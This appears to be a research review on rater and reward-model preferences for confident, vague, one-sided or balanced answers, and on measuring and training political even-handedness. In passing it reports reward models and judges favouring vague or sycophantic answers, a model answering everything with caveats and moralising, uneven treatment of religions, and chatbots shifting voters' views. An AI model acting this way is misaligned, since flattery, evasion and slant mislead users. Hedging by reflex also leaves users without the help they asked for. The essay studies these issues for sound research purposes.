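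"Vagueness" here means making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, a specific answer about exercise is that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while a vague answer is that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. Four open reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time, much more often than people did. Their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs.

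This is consistent with the evidence on hedging. A reward model can penalise "I'm not entirely sure" and still reward a string of safe generalities, because a vague answer claims little but need not sound unsure. The vague sentences about exercise, for example, express no doubt. Vagueness and hedging both protect the writer from being caught in an error, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that this is how vague statements avoid being penalised in training data. A hedge, however, also draws attention to the risk of error.

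An assistant trained against such a model could score well without taking a side. For example, it might answer the police question with "Police funding involves public safety, mental health, fairness and community trust, and successful cities address all of these priorities." This reply sounds sure and covers a lot of ground, but someone from either camp could have written it. It also isn't balanced, because it gives neither side's argument. The evidence on reward models is therefore stronger for a pressure to sound sure than for a pressure to choose a side, and some of it suggests that the result would be close to the avoidant answers that raters dislike.

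That suggestion is tentative. The vagueness test used questions about research on language processing, which needed expertise to judge, so the three human judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were looking for. Specific detail is also desirable in an answer about research methods, whereas on a value question a general statement may be all that both sides accept. The traits judged by recruited participants give mixed support to the idea that models exaggerate. Reward models chose the longer answer 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the answer with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21%. The models matched people on list formatting and favoured the sycophantic answer slightly less than people did.

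In tests of sycophancy, automated judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more agreeable answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with these judges may strengthen the reward for agreeing with users, even if the raters were indifferent.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

A reward model that turns small preferences into large ones must also favour some people's opinions over others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 opinion questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Each model scored every answer option. The study converted these scores into percentages, using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that handles more than two options, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

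The models differed considerably in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and did worse with some religious groups and with people at the political extremes. This order doesn't obviously predict the liberal lean that most models' default answers showed in PARETO.

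The shared order may partly reflect the method. A reward model that scores all the options about equally yields an even spread of opinion, which is closer to the views of a mixed group than to those of a group that mostly agrees. This could explain the poor match with people at the extremes even if the model doesn't reward moderate opinions. Most of the data are also from the third quarter of 2024, and the models are older than those that Fein and colleagues tested.

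Another of Elle's tests bears more directly on whether reward models favour a verdict. It includes questions that the information given can't settle, such as which of two men planted a bomb when witnesses only saw both running away. One option says that the answer is unknown. Across the whole test, a model called Beaver never gave that option the highest score, while two of OpenAssistant's models tended to favour it. OpenAssistant's third model, which Zhou and colleagues had used, leaned towards the answers that matched a stereotype. Reward models from a single organisation can thus differ in how they score "unknown", so it is hard to attribute one pressure to reward models in general.

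Elle also tried to steer the models towards the opinions of particular groups, for instance by instructing them to answer as a person of a given sex, age or political party. This barely changed which opinions they favoured, and most models matched the group better without such a prompt. A developer therefore can't rely on a prompt to make a reward model represent groups it otherwise matches poorly.

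## Why the studies disagree and which experiment would decide

The studies differ in what raters judged and how they judged it. The table includes the studies already described and two large analyses of human choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets for traits that preferred answers share. Prolific's self-published report, *The State of HUMAINE*, covers about 50,000 votes by people who had talked to two anonymous chatbots.

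| Study | Questions | Answers compared | Rating task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues, Arena | General | Ordinary model answers | Pick the better | Confident answers win, refusals lose |
| Findeis and colleagues, PRISM | Controversial | Ordinary model answers | Rank several | Confident answers win, admitted doubt costs little |
| Zhou and colleagues | General | With and without hedges | Pick the better | Hedges lose slightly |
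| Hosking and colleagues | Summaries, guides | Cautious, plain, assertive | Score separately | Cautious answers do worst |
| Stray and colleagues | 20 policy issues | One-sided, balanced, default | Score separately | Own side first, balanced close behind |
| Polarization Research Lab | 30 political topics | Default, told to be neutral | Compare for slant | Neutral answers preferred |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Endorsing, disapproving | Score separately | Agreement wins |
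| Movva and colleagues | Mostly subjective | Ordinary answers | Mostly pick the better | Varies by dataset |
| Prolific | Rater's own choice | Two live chatbots | Pick the better | Better-calibrated answers lose slightly |
| Fein and colleagues | Quiz questions | Hedged, flat | Reward model's score | Hedges lose heavily |

### Everyday prompts and known controversies

If raters simply preferred decisive answers, they should choose them on every kind of prompt. Movva and colleagues' analysis is the best test of this because it applies one method to several datasets without fixing the list of traits in advance.

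They first turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. This limit pushes each feature towards something a person can name, such as "uses emojis". GPT-5 described each feature after reading five pairs in which it was strong. A smaller model labelled 300 other pairs using the description, and the researchers dropped descriptions that didn't match the feature's actual values. Finally, they estimated how each feature related to raters' choices:

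P(rater picks A) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the logistic function. The weights α, β and γ are estimated from the data. Because the model includes ℓ, β measures how the feature relates to winning when both answers are the same length. The researchers also removed most questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding.

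The table lists the features closest to commitment, neutrality and doubt. The changes in win rate are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| HH-RLHF (early Anthropic data) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
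| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety data) | Definitive, instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
| Reddit (comments by people) | Definitive | +8 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Depends on the person's circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| PRISM | Neutral tone, no partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Doesn't present both sides' arguments | 0 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
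| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |

Definitive answers did well on Reddit and in the safety data, and noncommittal ones did badly on Arena. But in PRISM, where raters were encouraged to raise contentious topics, definitive opinions did badly. The PRISM result is evidence against the idea that raters generally prefer answers that take a clear side.

PRISM is weaker evidence that raters want balance. Movva and colleagues say its raters prefer answers that present multiple viewpoints, citing the gains for neutral tone and for neutral discussion of religion (also +9). But an answer can be neutral in tone without presenting any viewpoints, and the feature closest to one-sidedness made no difference. Raters' agreement or disagreement with the answers could also explain the −8, since one-sided answers in PARETO lost more approval with opponents than they gained with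 supporters.

The descriptions are also approximate. One PRISM feature, "neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions", gained 5 points, while another, "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone", lost 8. The two features must differ in some way that their descriptions leave out.

Context can also make preference results misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read examples and found that these answers brought up the environment when users wanted outfits for a formal event or help building a website. Similarly, a two-sided answer might lose because the user didn't think the question had two sides.

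Community Alignment and PRISM both asked raters to start conversations guided by their values, but Community Alignment provides little evidence about neutrality. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, so they often differed in whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's came from one model instructed to write four answers reflecting diverse values, so they differed mainly in content. Votes can reveal a preference only about something that varies between the answers, so if all the answers on abortion present both sides, the vote contains no information about balance.

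### Balanced answers and evasive ones

Results also depend on what the decisive answer is compared with. Raters will seem to prefer a clear side if the alternative is evasive, but may prefer balance if it is a careful two-sided answer. PRISM's raters disliked both definitive opinions and refusals to give one, which fits a preference for substantive answers that don't push a conclusion.

The same dataset shows how much substance matters. Answers that gave substantive information on abortion gained 11 points, and answers without it on Israel and Palestine lost 18. A bare "yes", about as decisive as an answer can be, lost 32 points, while answers that gave an unequivocal yes gained 3.

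Arena's penalty for refusals is much weaker evidence of how voters would treat an assistant that declines to take a position on a controversy such as gun control. Where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had usually declined to write something sexual or otherwise toxic, the other had complied, and voters nearly always chose the one that complied.

Measuring hedging and refusal as a single feature can also make hedging look worse than it is. In the safety data, definitive answers beat answers that hedged or refused by 9 points, but hedged and tentative language gained 3 points when measured as a separate feature.

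Raters may disagree about whether an answer is balanced or evasive, and the same rater may judge it differently at different times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a PRISM annotator who scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 out of 100 once and 54 another time. They suggest that the reply can seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind.

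### Choosing between answers or scoring them one at a time

Arena's voters chose between two answers, while PARETO's participants scored each answer separately. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, say that comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers. They cite an earlier survey of the field for this claim and offer no new data. If they are right, the rating format could explain some of the apparent preference for confident answers.

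The clearest experiment on this used automated judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers each of four open models preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive and asked again. The preference flipped in 35.5% of cases when the models compared the answers directly, and in 9.0% when they scored them separately.

The effect wasn't specific to assertiveness. Making the losing answer wordier or more flattering reversed the result in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in under 10% of cases when the answers were scored separately. Direct comparison seems to magnify any visible difference between two answers. In another test, the answers followed formatting instructions equally well. When the judges scored them separately, they gave identical scores 85 to 93% of the time, but they called a tie in only 2 to 7% of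 direct comparisons.

People may behave differently from these models, and scoring answers separately can hide preferences between them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), about 80% of answers scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and human annotators gave many of them full marks. When scores are that high, there is little room to rate one good answer above another. So although the own-side premium in PARETO was 0.06, a clear majority of the same people could still pick the own-side answer if they had to choose.

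The format can't explain the whole disagreement. Participants in the Polarization Research Lab's survey saw answers side by side and still preferred the neutral ones, and PRISM's raters, who also compared answers, scored definitive opinions lower. The format probably affects the size of a preference more than its direction.

### "Which is better?" and "Is this fair?"

How well balanced answers score depends on what raters are asked. In PARETO, the answer from participants' own side led the balanced one by about 8% on approval but by at most 2% on fairness. Surveys that ask about slant and fairness will therefore probably make balance look more popular than a simple vote would.

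Prolific's data suggest that the wording of a question matters less when raters answer several together. Its raters compared two chatbots on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and also picked an overall winner. A single factor explained 65% of the variation in the five ratings, so most raters seem to have relied mainly on one general impression. In about 17% of votes, however, raters preferred the overall loser on at least one of the four specific qualities. Votes in which they trusted the loser more were concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion, which include some of the topics where people disagree most.

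This supports the earlier doubt about whether approval in a survey predicts choice.

### Length and layout

Balanced answers usually need more words, and they suit headings such as "For" and "Against". On Arena, where structured formatting and length were the two most rewarded traits, a balanced answer could win votes for its layout alone. Movva and colleagues found a 19-point gain for headings, lists and bold type even after they adjusted for length. In Community Alignment, answers in prose lost 48 points to answers with lists, although an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

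Preferences about length are less consistent. In Prolific's data, longer answers did slightly worse, and the wordier answer won only about 15% of the time. PARETO's short, unformatted answers avoided the problems of both length and layout, though this may have made the balanced ones less clear. Length and layout don't support any of the four accounts, but they can make balance look more popular in one study and less popular in another.

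### Do raters have a stable preference at all?

A more basic possibility is that many raters have no settled view about balance and form one when asked. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that much of the data used to train assistants has this problem, especially on questions of value. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

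Ghafouri and colleagues separate four things that a rating may reflect:

- no real opinion, as when a rater scores an exchange of greetings
- an opinion that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out
- a fault in the measurement, such as a misread task
- a genuine preference

The researchers looked for raters who had scored nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of such scores (20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of these 136 pairs, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as showing no real opinion and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. One annotator had scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The sample is small and was selected for inconsistency, so it can't be used to estimate how common each type is among all ratings.

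Their most striking figure comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But the annotators were rating prompts, not choosing between answers, so the figure can't be applied to preferences between decisive and balanced answers.

According to the paper's abstract, this filtering also moves average harm ratings by over 13 points. In the detailed results, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that. The more consistent annotators also gave higher harm ratings, which may partly be an artefact of the scale, because someone who gives almost every prompt 100 has little opportunity to be inconsistent.

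Random ratings would weaken a measured preference but not reverse it. If 60% of people with a real preference choose the decisive answer but 30% of all votes are coin flips, the decisive answer wins 57% of the time. Opinions formed on the spot are a bigger problem because they depend on cues. A survey that mentions fairness could make raters think about balance, while a voting site that asks which answer is better could make them think about usefulness. Both results would then be real without being evidence of a lasting preference.

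Prolific tried to predict which of two chatbots a person would pick, using traits such as length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and quality. Accuracy peaked at about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Better models, more information about the rater and an automated judge that read both conversations barely improved it. The remaining third could be noise, or it could be a stable preference that Prolific hasn't learned to measure. To find out, the company plans to show the same people the same comparisons twice.

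In *Peering Through Preferences*, an additional annotator matched the consensus of the others on 62.7% of comparisons. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 66%, because annotators could also choose "equal", which lowered chance agreement. Both figures still suggest that even a perfect account of what raters reward would often mispredict an individual vote.

One of Prolific's failed attempts to predict people's choices involved decisiveness. The researchers had a language model explain choices that people had already made, and it cited traits such as "commits to a recommendation". When they scored conversations for these traits without revealing the winner, the new scores made predictions 1.4 points worse. The explanations had sounded plausible only because the model had been shown the winner. Prolific still suggests that close votes may depend on whether an answer commits instead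 of hedging, but this test does not support that idea.

### An experiment that would decide

An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by varying side-taking and confidence independently. For each question, researchers would write six answers: one for, one against and one balanced, each in a confident and a hedged version. The experiment would also remove the differences that make existing studies hard to compare.

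- **Questions.** Half would turn on values and half on unsettled evidence.
- **Answers.** All six would have the same length and plain formatting, and none would refuse. The researchers could rewrite both answers in each pair, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Supporters and opponents would check that the answers made their case well.
- **Raters.** Each question would have equal numbers of supporters and opponents, and a third group with no opinion.
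- **Tasks.** Some raters would score answers separately and others would choose between two, with ties allowed. Within each group, half would judge which answer is better and half which is fairer. Everyone would see a few items again a week later.

The choices could then go into one equation. For answers A and B,

log-odds of choosing A = a(side_A − side_B) + b(confidence_A − confidence_B) + c(agreement_A − agreement_B)

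"Side" is 1 for a decisive answer and 0 for a balanced one. "Confidence" is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hedged one. "Agreement" is 1 if the answer takes the rater's side, −1 if it takes the other side, and 0 if it is balanced or the rater is undecided. So *a* measures raters' preference for side-taking itself, *b* their preference for confidence, and *c* their preference for agreement.

PARETO's approval scores give rough first estimates of a, the effect of side-taking, and c, the effect of agreement. The own-side premium gives a + c = 0.06, and the larger drop for opposing answers gives a − c = −0.21, so a = −0.075 and c = 0.135, a mild dislike of side-taking and a stronger taste for agreement. But these estimates are valid only if people like agreement exactly as much as they dislike disagreement. If disagreement bothers them more, a will come out negative even though they don't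 dislike side-taking.

Undecided raters can resolve this ambiguity, because their choice between a decisive and a balanced answer depends on a alone. The accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Own side or balanced? | Opposing side or balanced? | Undecided raters | Reward models compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear side | Own side | Opposing side | Decisive | Similar |
| Balance (strong version) | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced | Similar |
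| Agreement | Own side | Balanced | No consistent choice | Similar |
| Reward models and judges | Nearly even | Nearly even | Nearly even | Much stronger preferences |

The most informative test for interpreting the Arena results would have raters choose between a balanced answer that sounds confident and a decisive answer that hedges. Undecided raters who want the assistant to take a side should pick the decisive answer, and those who want it to sound sure should pick the balanced one. If the balanced answer wins easily, the evidence on confidence gives developers no reason to expect that votes will push assistants towards taking sides.

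Using both value questions and empirical ones would show whether b depends on the subject. Raters barely penalised admitted doubt in PRISM's conversations on controversial topics, so b may be close to zero on value questions and larger on empirical ones. If comparing answers makes raters prefer confidence, b should be large when they choose between answers and small when they score each answer separately.

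The experiment would be feasible. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes about 780 independent choices, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Five key comparisons, two kinds of question and three groups of raters make 30 combinations, or about 23,400 choices. That would take around 1,200 people making 20 choices each. The true number would be higher because one person's choices are not fully independent, and separate scores and the second wording would add to it. For comparison, PARETO had 7,434 participants.

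To test whether reward models exaggerate raters' preferences, the researchers should also train a new reward model on these raters' votes for half of the questions, have it score the answers to the other half, and estimate a, b and c from its scores. If these estimates are much larger than the raters' own, the exaggeration comes from the model. The model has to be new because existing ones learned from other people's votes, so a difference between them and these raters could just mean that the two groups of people disagree.

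## What the pressure does to even-handedness

If ratings push an assistant towards taking sides, the effect on even-handedness depends on whose side it learns to take. If most raters share a political leaning and the assistant sides with them, it might write a strong case for taxing the wealthy and a weak one against, regardless of who asks. If it sides with each user, a conservative and a liberal would get equally strong answers, but neither would see the other's case.

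Some evidence supports the second effect. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits people's replies in real discussions into claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer covers. Answers cover fewer claims once the user has revealed a belief.

Ratings are a poor way to correct uneven treatment of opposing sides, because a rater usually sees answers to only one prompt. She may notice that an answer leaves out her side, but she can't tell whether the assistant would have refused the same request for the opposing side or put less effort into it. Developers who want even-handedness therefore have to define it, test for it and train for it separately.

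### Why developers want balance

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives two reasons for even-handedness. The company wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. It also wants to respect users' independence, which a model fails to do if it argues more persuasively for one side or doesn't engage with some arguments.

The first reason is partly commercial, since an assistant has customers across the political spectrum, and PARETO suggests that balanced answers win approval from both sides. The second reason applies more strongly to an assistant than to a newspaper columnist. A columnist's readers know her politics and can read someone else, while one model talks to millions of people who may not know which way it leans. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment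 by Yujin Potter and colleagues with 935 voters, in which short conversations with language models lowered stated support for Donald Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters. Some of those supporters may have changed their minds for good reasons, but if a developer lets raters' preferences determine an assistant's political lean, those preferences also determine the direction of such effects.

The US government added a third reason in July 2025, when the White House issued an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order doesn't cover the assistants that companies offer the public,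 but a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to make its main models neutral too. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models, so its own neutrality is open to dispute.

Under the standards Anthropic published in November 2025, Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If a user asks for the best case for a viewpoint, Claude should usually provide it, in terms its supporters would recognise. Businesses that build products on Claude can configure it differently. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, the assistant should similarly take an objective point of view by default and should not steer users.

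So both companies treat balance as a default that users can override. A model should give both sides when a user asks whether gun control is a good idea, but it should write a persuasive essay against gun control if the user asks for one.

### Why balance can be the wrong default

The simplest objection to balance is that it can be unhelpful, for example to a voter who already knows both sides of the police budget debate and wants a judgement. Phan and colleagues describe a model that answers every political prompt with caveats, moralising and both sides' views, without reaching a conclusion. It treats everyone alike but isn't much help to anyone. They also reject the idea that a strong opinion is a sign of bias, which they define as applying different standards to similar things. In their example, a person who says "I hate cats" isn't biased against cats if he dislikes all animals equally.

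A second objection is that claiming neutrality can be less candid than stating a view. Suppose an assistant leans one way whenever a test forces it to choose, but tells users that it takes no position. The lean may still affect which arguments it puts first, or which it supports with a statistic and which it introduces with "critics claim". Users can't allow for the lean unless the assistant states its view and its reasons.

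Fisher and colleagues (2025), cited in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), argue that removing all political judgement is neither feasible nor necessarily desirable. Tam (2026) makes a related point about framing in *The Neutral Mask*. A model that can give the arguments about abortion still has to lead with either rights or risks, and either name particular laws or speak in general terms.

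The objection about usefulness is strongest on questions that depend mostly on evidence, where a model trained on a large literature may have a judgement worth hearing. On a question of values, a model's verdict mostly reflects choices made in its training, and the user has little reason to defer to it. The objection about candour is harder to answer, because an assistant's answers can still lean to one side when it withholds its opinion. That is a reason to measure slant and publish the results, whatever default a developer chooses. Fisher and colleagues' point rules out perfect neutrality, but some answers are still much more even-handed than others.

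### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic tests even-handedness by giving a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one essay favouring Democratic healthcare policy and another favouring Republican policy. The November 2025 version has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Users in these prompts ask for persuasive essays, stories, jokes, assessments of evidence and the model's opinion, among other things. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

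- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance with a "however" or an "although".
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the first four about equal. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. All of these models have since had successors.

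Anthropic graded Claude with its own model, Sonnet 4.5, which invites suspicion. When GPT-5 regraded a subsample, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. A bigger worry is that the Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation, which included the company's guidance on even-handedness. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt, though Gemini still did best. Anthropic says that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so Claude's lead over GPT-5 may partly come from its prompt.

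### Even-handed pairs of one-sided answers

A model can score well on even-handedness when each of its answers is one-sided. Suppose it writes two equally excellent essays, one for gun control and one against, and neither includes counterarguments. The pair is even-handed, but someone who reads only one essay learns nothing about the other side.

Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, but only 35% of its answers mentioned the other side. Both answers can therefore have mentioned it in at most 35% of pairs, so at least 59% of pairs were even-handed although one or both answers left out the opposing view. Leaving it out is often what the user wanted, since a persuasive essay is supposed to persuade. But the even-handedness score alone can't distinguish a model that argues a side on request from one that flatters each user, so an assistant trained on its users' clicks to agree with everyone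 could score very well.

The reverse also happens, when each answer looks reasonable alone but the pair is uneven. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity and then Islam. For Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms and blamed the religion's institutions and teachings. For Islam, it declined a "blanket attack", offered narrower criticisms and distinguished the religion from extremists and oppressive laws. OpenAI's own political-bias evaluation would have trouble catching this because, according to Phan and colleagues, it scores single answers for five kinds of bias and has no matched prompts to test whether the model helps equally.

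Phan and colleagues therefore use two scores. Their models had to argue for and against matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. An automated judge read both answers together and scored how symmetrical their rhetoric was, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats and unrepresentative examples. Another judge scored how helpful each answer was on its own. A model that hedges everything scores well on symmetry but badly on helpfulness, while one that adopts whatever slant the prompt invites does the opposite.

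They also ran Anthropic's paired prompts on models from 2026, with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

| Model | Anthropic's paired prompts | Symmetrical rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The first column can't safely be compared with Anthropic's own results because the judges and settings differ, so Grok 4.3's 53% doesn't prove that Grok became less even-handed after Grok 4. Comparing across each row is more informative. GPT-5.5 gives both sides similar help nine times in ten, but a judge with a long list of things to look for often rates its rhetoric as favouring one side. Anthropic warns that the more dimensions a test like this includes, the fewer models will pass it.

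### How many viewpoints an answer covers

Paired prompts suit disputes with two sides. For questions with more than two, researchers count how many viewpoints an answer includes. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls an answer "Overton-pluralistic" if it contains all the reasonable answers to a question. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.

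In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,208 Americans to rate how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. They grouped participants by opinion and counted a group as covered if its rating of an answer passed a threshold. Their OvertonScore is the share of groups covered. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 highest, so a typical answer left most opinion groups feeling unrepresented.

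A perfect score of 1 may not be desirable. Stray and colleagues point out that adding a viewpoint can never lower the OvertonScore, although it may lower other groups' approval and make the answer harder to read. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a check on this. Alongside coverage, the survey's authors would measure validity, the share of an answer's viewpoints that people actually hold or find defensible:

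coverage = supported views in the answer / all supported views

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

Suppose people hold four views on a question, and an answer lists three of them plus three that nobody holds. Its coverage is 75% and its validity is 50%. Someone still has to decide which views count as supported, and a poor decision leads to false balance.

Covering a range of views also differs from sounding neutral. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between OvertonScore and political neutrality. An answer can sound neutral by saying so little that few people will find their view in it.

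Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEBATEQA*, measured coverage without asking people to rate each answer. They collected 2,941 debatable questions and used GPT-4 to write several viewpoints on each from web documents, which annotators then checked. Their "Perspective Diversity" measure has a small language model read an assistant's answer and then estimates how predictable each viewpoint has become. It uses perplexity, the standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

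perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each word)

(Strictly, the average is over tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Text expressing a viewpoint is less surprising if the answer already contains that viewpoint, so a lower score means better coverage. A second measure, "Dispute Awareness", records whether the answer acknowledges that people disagree.

Nearly all of the 12 models tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, usually recognised a dispute. According to one of the two judges, GPT-4o did so in 95% of answers and the weakest model in 72%. The models differed more in coverage, where lower scores are better and GPT-4o scored 3.07 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 5.28. But the five models with the best coverage all averaged more than 380 tokens per answer, while the other seven averaged 255 or fewer. Longer answers have room for more viewpoints, so much of the difference may be due to length.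 If so, a reward model that penalises long answers would also reduce coverage. Coverage also improved when Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for a comprehensive answer, with its score falling from 3.91 to 2.13.

### Training for balance

If raters' preferences don't reliably produce even-handed answers, a developer can have answers judged against a written standard instead of asking raters which answer they prefer. Methods for doing this differ in who applies the standard and in how much they still rely on raters' preferences.

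Anthropic has used character training on political topics since early 2024. It writes down traits it wants the model to have and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit them better. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss abortion or gun control without giving personal opinions. In this part of training, a written description replaces raters' preferences. Anthropic calls the process experimental and has not published a result that isolates its effect, so the system prompt could have contributed as much as the training to the Claude models' scores of 94% and 95%.

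Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*, kept human raters but changed their task. Four expert writers produced 300 questions and answers on controversial topics. Annotators read Wikipedia's policy on neutrality, trained on half of the examples and scored the rest from 0 to 5 for neutrality. On the American drinking age, a rant against the law scored 0, a polite summary of the case for lowering the age scored 2, and a short account of both sides scored 4. The researchers trained a reward model on these scores and used it to train a model with about 20 billion parameters.

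The table gives results for topics that were not in the training data. An automated judge labelled the answers.

| Model | Neutral | Gives supporting details | Oversimplifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 55% | 27% |
| Original, with written instructions | 80% | 31% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on good examples, with instructions | 98% | 66% | 31% |
| The same plus reinforcement learning, with instructions | 99% | 86% | 9% |

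The instructions alone nearly doubled the share of neutral answers, but those answers had fewer details and oversimplified about twice as often. A developer who measured only neutrality would have missed these flaws, which resemble the vague style that reward models favour. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning made little difference to neutrality but greatly improved the substance of the answers. The judge matched the annotators' labels 95% of the time, so a one-point difference in neutrality is hard to trust, but the gains in detail are too large to dismiss as judge error.

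A written standard also contains choices that people can dispute. Wikipedia's policy requires editors to show how much support each view has and to avoid giving a fringe view false parity. Hoffmann and colleagues gave their writers this policy, except that they allowed widely held moral positions to stand on an equal footing with peer-reviewed studies. That is defensible for the questions they chose, because they left out topics with a scientific consensus, according to an earlier version of the work, *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The same rule would invite false balance if applied to a question of fact.

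Phan and colleagues removed human raters altogether. For each topic, a model wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and an automated judge placed each new answer on a scale between them. The reward for prompts meant to teach balance was

reward = balance × helpfulness

where balance is highest at the midpoint of the scale. Because the two scores are multiplied, an unhelpful answer earns nothing however neutral it is. Other prompts rewarded helpfulness alone. After training on about 1,000 prompts, the small model Qwen3-14B improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's paired prompts, from 20.9% to 61.5% on symmetrical rhetoric and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness.

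The last two gains are partly expected, since the judges in training and in testing looked for similar things. The first gain is better evidence, because Anthropic's prompts differ considerably from those used in training. Its weakness is that a language model defined the two ends of the scale. If that model wrote a mild left-leaning answer and an extreme right-leaning one, their midpoint would lean right, and training would teach that right-leaning answers are balanced.

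Other researchers directly reward models for covering more viewpoints. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this training produced concise answers that covered more human viewpoints than answers from larger models that were only instructed to do so. Its evaluation requires the viewpoints to be distinct, which should stop a model from scoring well by repeating one view in different words.

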